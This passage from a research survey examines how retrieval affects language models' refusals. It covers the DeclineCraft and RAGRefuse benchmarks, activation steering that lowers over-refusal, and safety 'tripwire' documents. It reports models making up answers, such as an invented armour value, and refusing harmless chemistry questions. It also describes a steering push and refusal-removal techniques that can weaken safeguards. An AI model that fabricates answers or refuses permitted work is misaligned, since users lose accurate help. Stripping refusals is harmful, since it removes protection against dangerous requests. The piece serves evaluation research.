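A test of this skill also needs questions that the system can answer, or a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. They built a corpus from the March 2025 version of the game's wiki, then wrote 700 questions that the corpus could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented later. One of those 300 was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. A good response would say that the information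 is missing, but one model said that the item didn't exist and answered zero, and another made up a value of eight.

An instruction to use only the supplied text can make models too cautious. Given one such instruction from RefusalBench, an earlier benchmark, models declined many questions that the corpus could answer. The default retriever found the relevant passage for 91% of these questions, so retrieval failures probably don't explain all of the unanswered questions.

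Compared with no retrieval, a single search in *DeclineCraft* significantly raised the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Joren and colleagues instead found that documents made models decline less. Differences in the questions may explain the conflicting results. If a *DeclineCraft* question asks about copper horse armour, a retrieved list of the existing types could help a model detect that copper isn't among them.

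Thakur and colleagues also found that some common upgrades undo part of this benefit. In 30 of the 40 combinations, models correctly declined to answer significantly less often when they could request up to two more rounds of searches, while average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also made correct declines less frequent, as did rewriting the query and re-ranking the results. Larger models answered more questions correctly but weren't significantly better at declining. A developer who chose a model and a retriever by accuracy alone could therefore end up with a system that more often answers when it should decline.

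### When documents make a model refuse too much

Most of the safety tests measure whether documents make a model refuse too little. RAGRefuse, a benchmark introduced in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tests for over-refusal. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which may be harmful. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category.

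Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test set, while Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model tested in detail rarely refused when all the retrieved passages were harmless, but refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose. It refused chemistry questions most often. The model could refuse to answer a chemist's legitimate question because the retriever returned a harmful passage.

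The 53.4% may include answers that the model withheld because it lacked information. The prompt limited it to the supplied passages, and if all of them were harmful, they might not answer a harmless question. A model that followed its instructions would then reply that it couldn't answer, and the judge, whose categories include indirect refusals, could count that reply as one. The test needs to separate unwillingness from lack of information, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser tried to do for harmful requests.

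To reduce over-refusal, the researchers changed the model's internal activity as it wrote. They averaged that activity for harmless questions the model answered, did the same for harmless questions it refused because of contaminated documents, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector v pointing from refusing towards answering. At one chosen layer of the network, they replaced the activity h for each new token with

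h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. This requires no retraining. It lowered the refusal rate on harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen.

The paper claims that the method preserves refusals of harmful requests, but its results table covers only harmless questions. This omission is serious because the method applies the same push to every request, including harmful ones. Yu and colleagues tested "uncensored" models made with a related technique that removes a refusal pattern altogether. For the paper's results, the researchers also chose the layer and strength that produced the most direct answers on a slice of the test set, which favours a strong push and probably overstates the benefit. Before using the method, an operator would need to know how often the adjusted model answers the benchmark's harmful questions.

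Operators therefore have to tune two error rates together. A stricter prompt or filter may restore refusals of harmful requests but also block more harmless ones, while steering may let through more of both. The training method in *SafeSearch* did well on harmful requests and ordinary trivia, but neither test contains many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

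### Retrieving reasons to refuse

Relevance might also be useful as a defence. If a retriever is good at finding text related to a harmful request, an operator could add documents to the corpus that tell the system to reject such requests. Nawal and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal of this kind by Buonocore and Parimbelli, who call the documents "knowledge tripwires".

Much would depend on what the documents contain and how the system uses them. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages that merely argued against a harmful act usually backfired. The page about bomb threats, for example, contained instructions for staff but no rule for how the model should handle the user's request. A retrieved safety policy could state such a rule directly. Safer still, the system could refuse automatically when it retrieves a marked document, so that the model never has to interpret it.

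In the earlier test of agents that retrieve their own notes, examples of past refusals helped somewhat, but the agents also began to decline harmless tasks. A tripwire system would have the same problem, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may use nearly the same words and retrieve the same document.

OpenAI has used safety policies to generate training examples for its reasoning models. Applying that approach to requests that include retrieved documents would teach the model to follow the policy without retrieving it each time.

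### Testing the strongest models with search on and off

Researchers tested most of these safety remedies on small open models, and none of the safety experiments in this section used a model released in 2026. Nawal and colleagues' tests of commercial models suggest that the newest systems may have fewer refusals to restore, since opposing pages barely affected o4-mini, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But those models are also old, and the tests gave the model the page's address instead of letting it search.

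OpenAI measured GPT-5's false claims with browsing on and off, and a safety test could usefully follow the same design. It would give the same model the same harmful requests with search enabled and disabled, keeping all other instructions and safeguards the same. A refusal rate measured only with search enabled can't show whether search changed it.

The developer would also need to report how often the model actually searched. An agent that refuses nearly every harmful request before searching may be very safe in ordinary use, but its results would be weak evidence of how it behaves when a user uploads a document or a fixed pipeline adds one. A second test could supply relevant documents with every request and include harmless questions on the same subjects to check for over-refusal.
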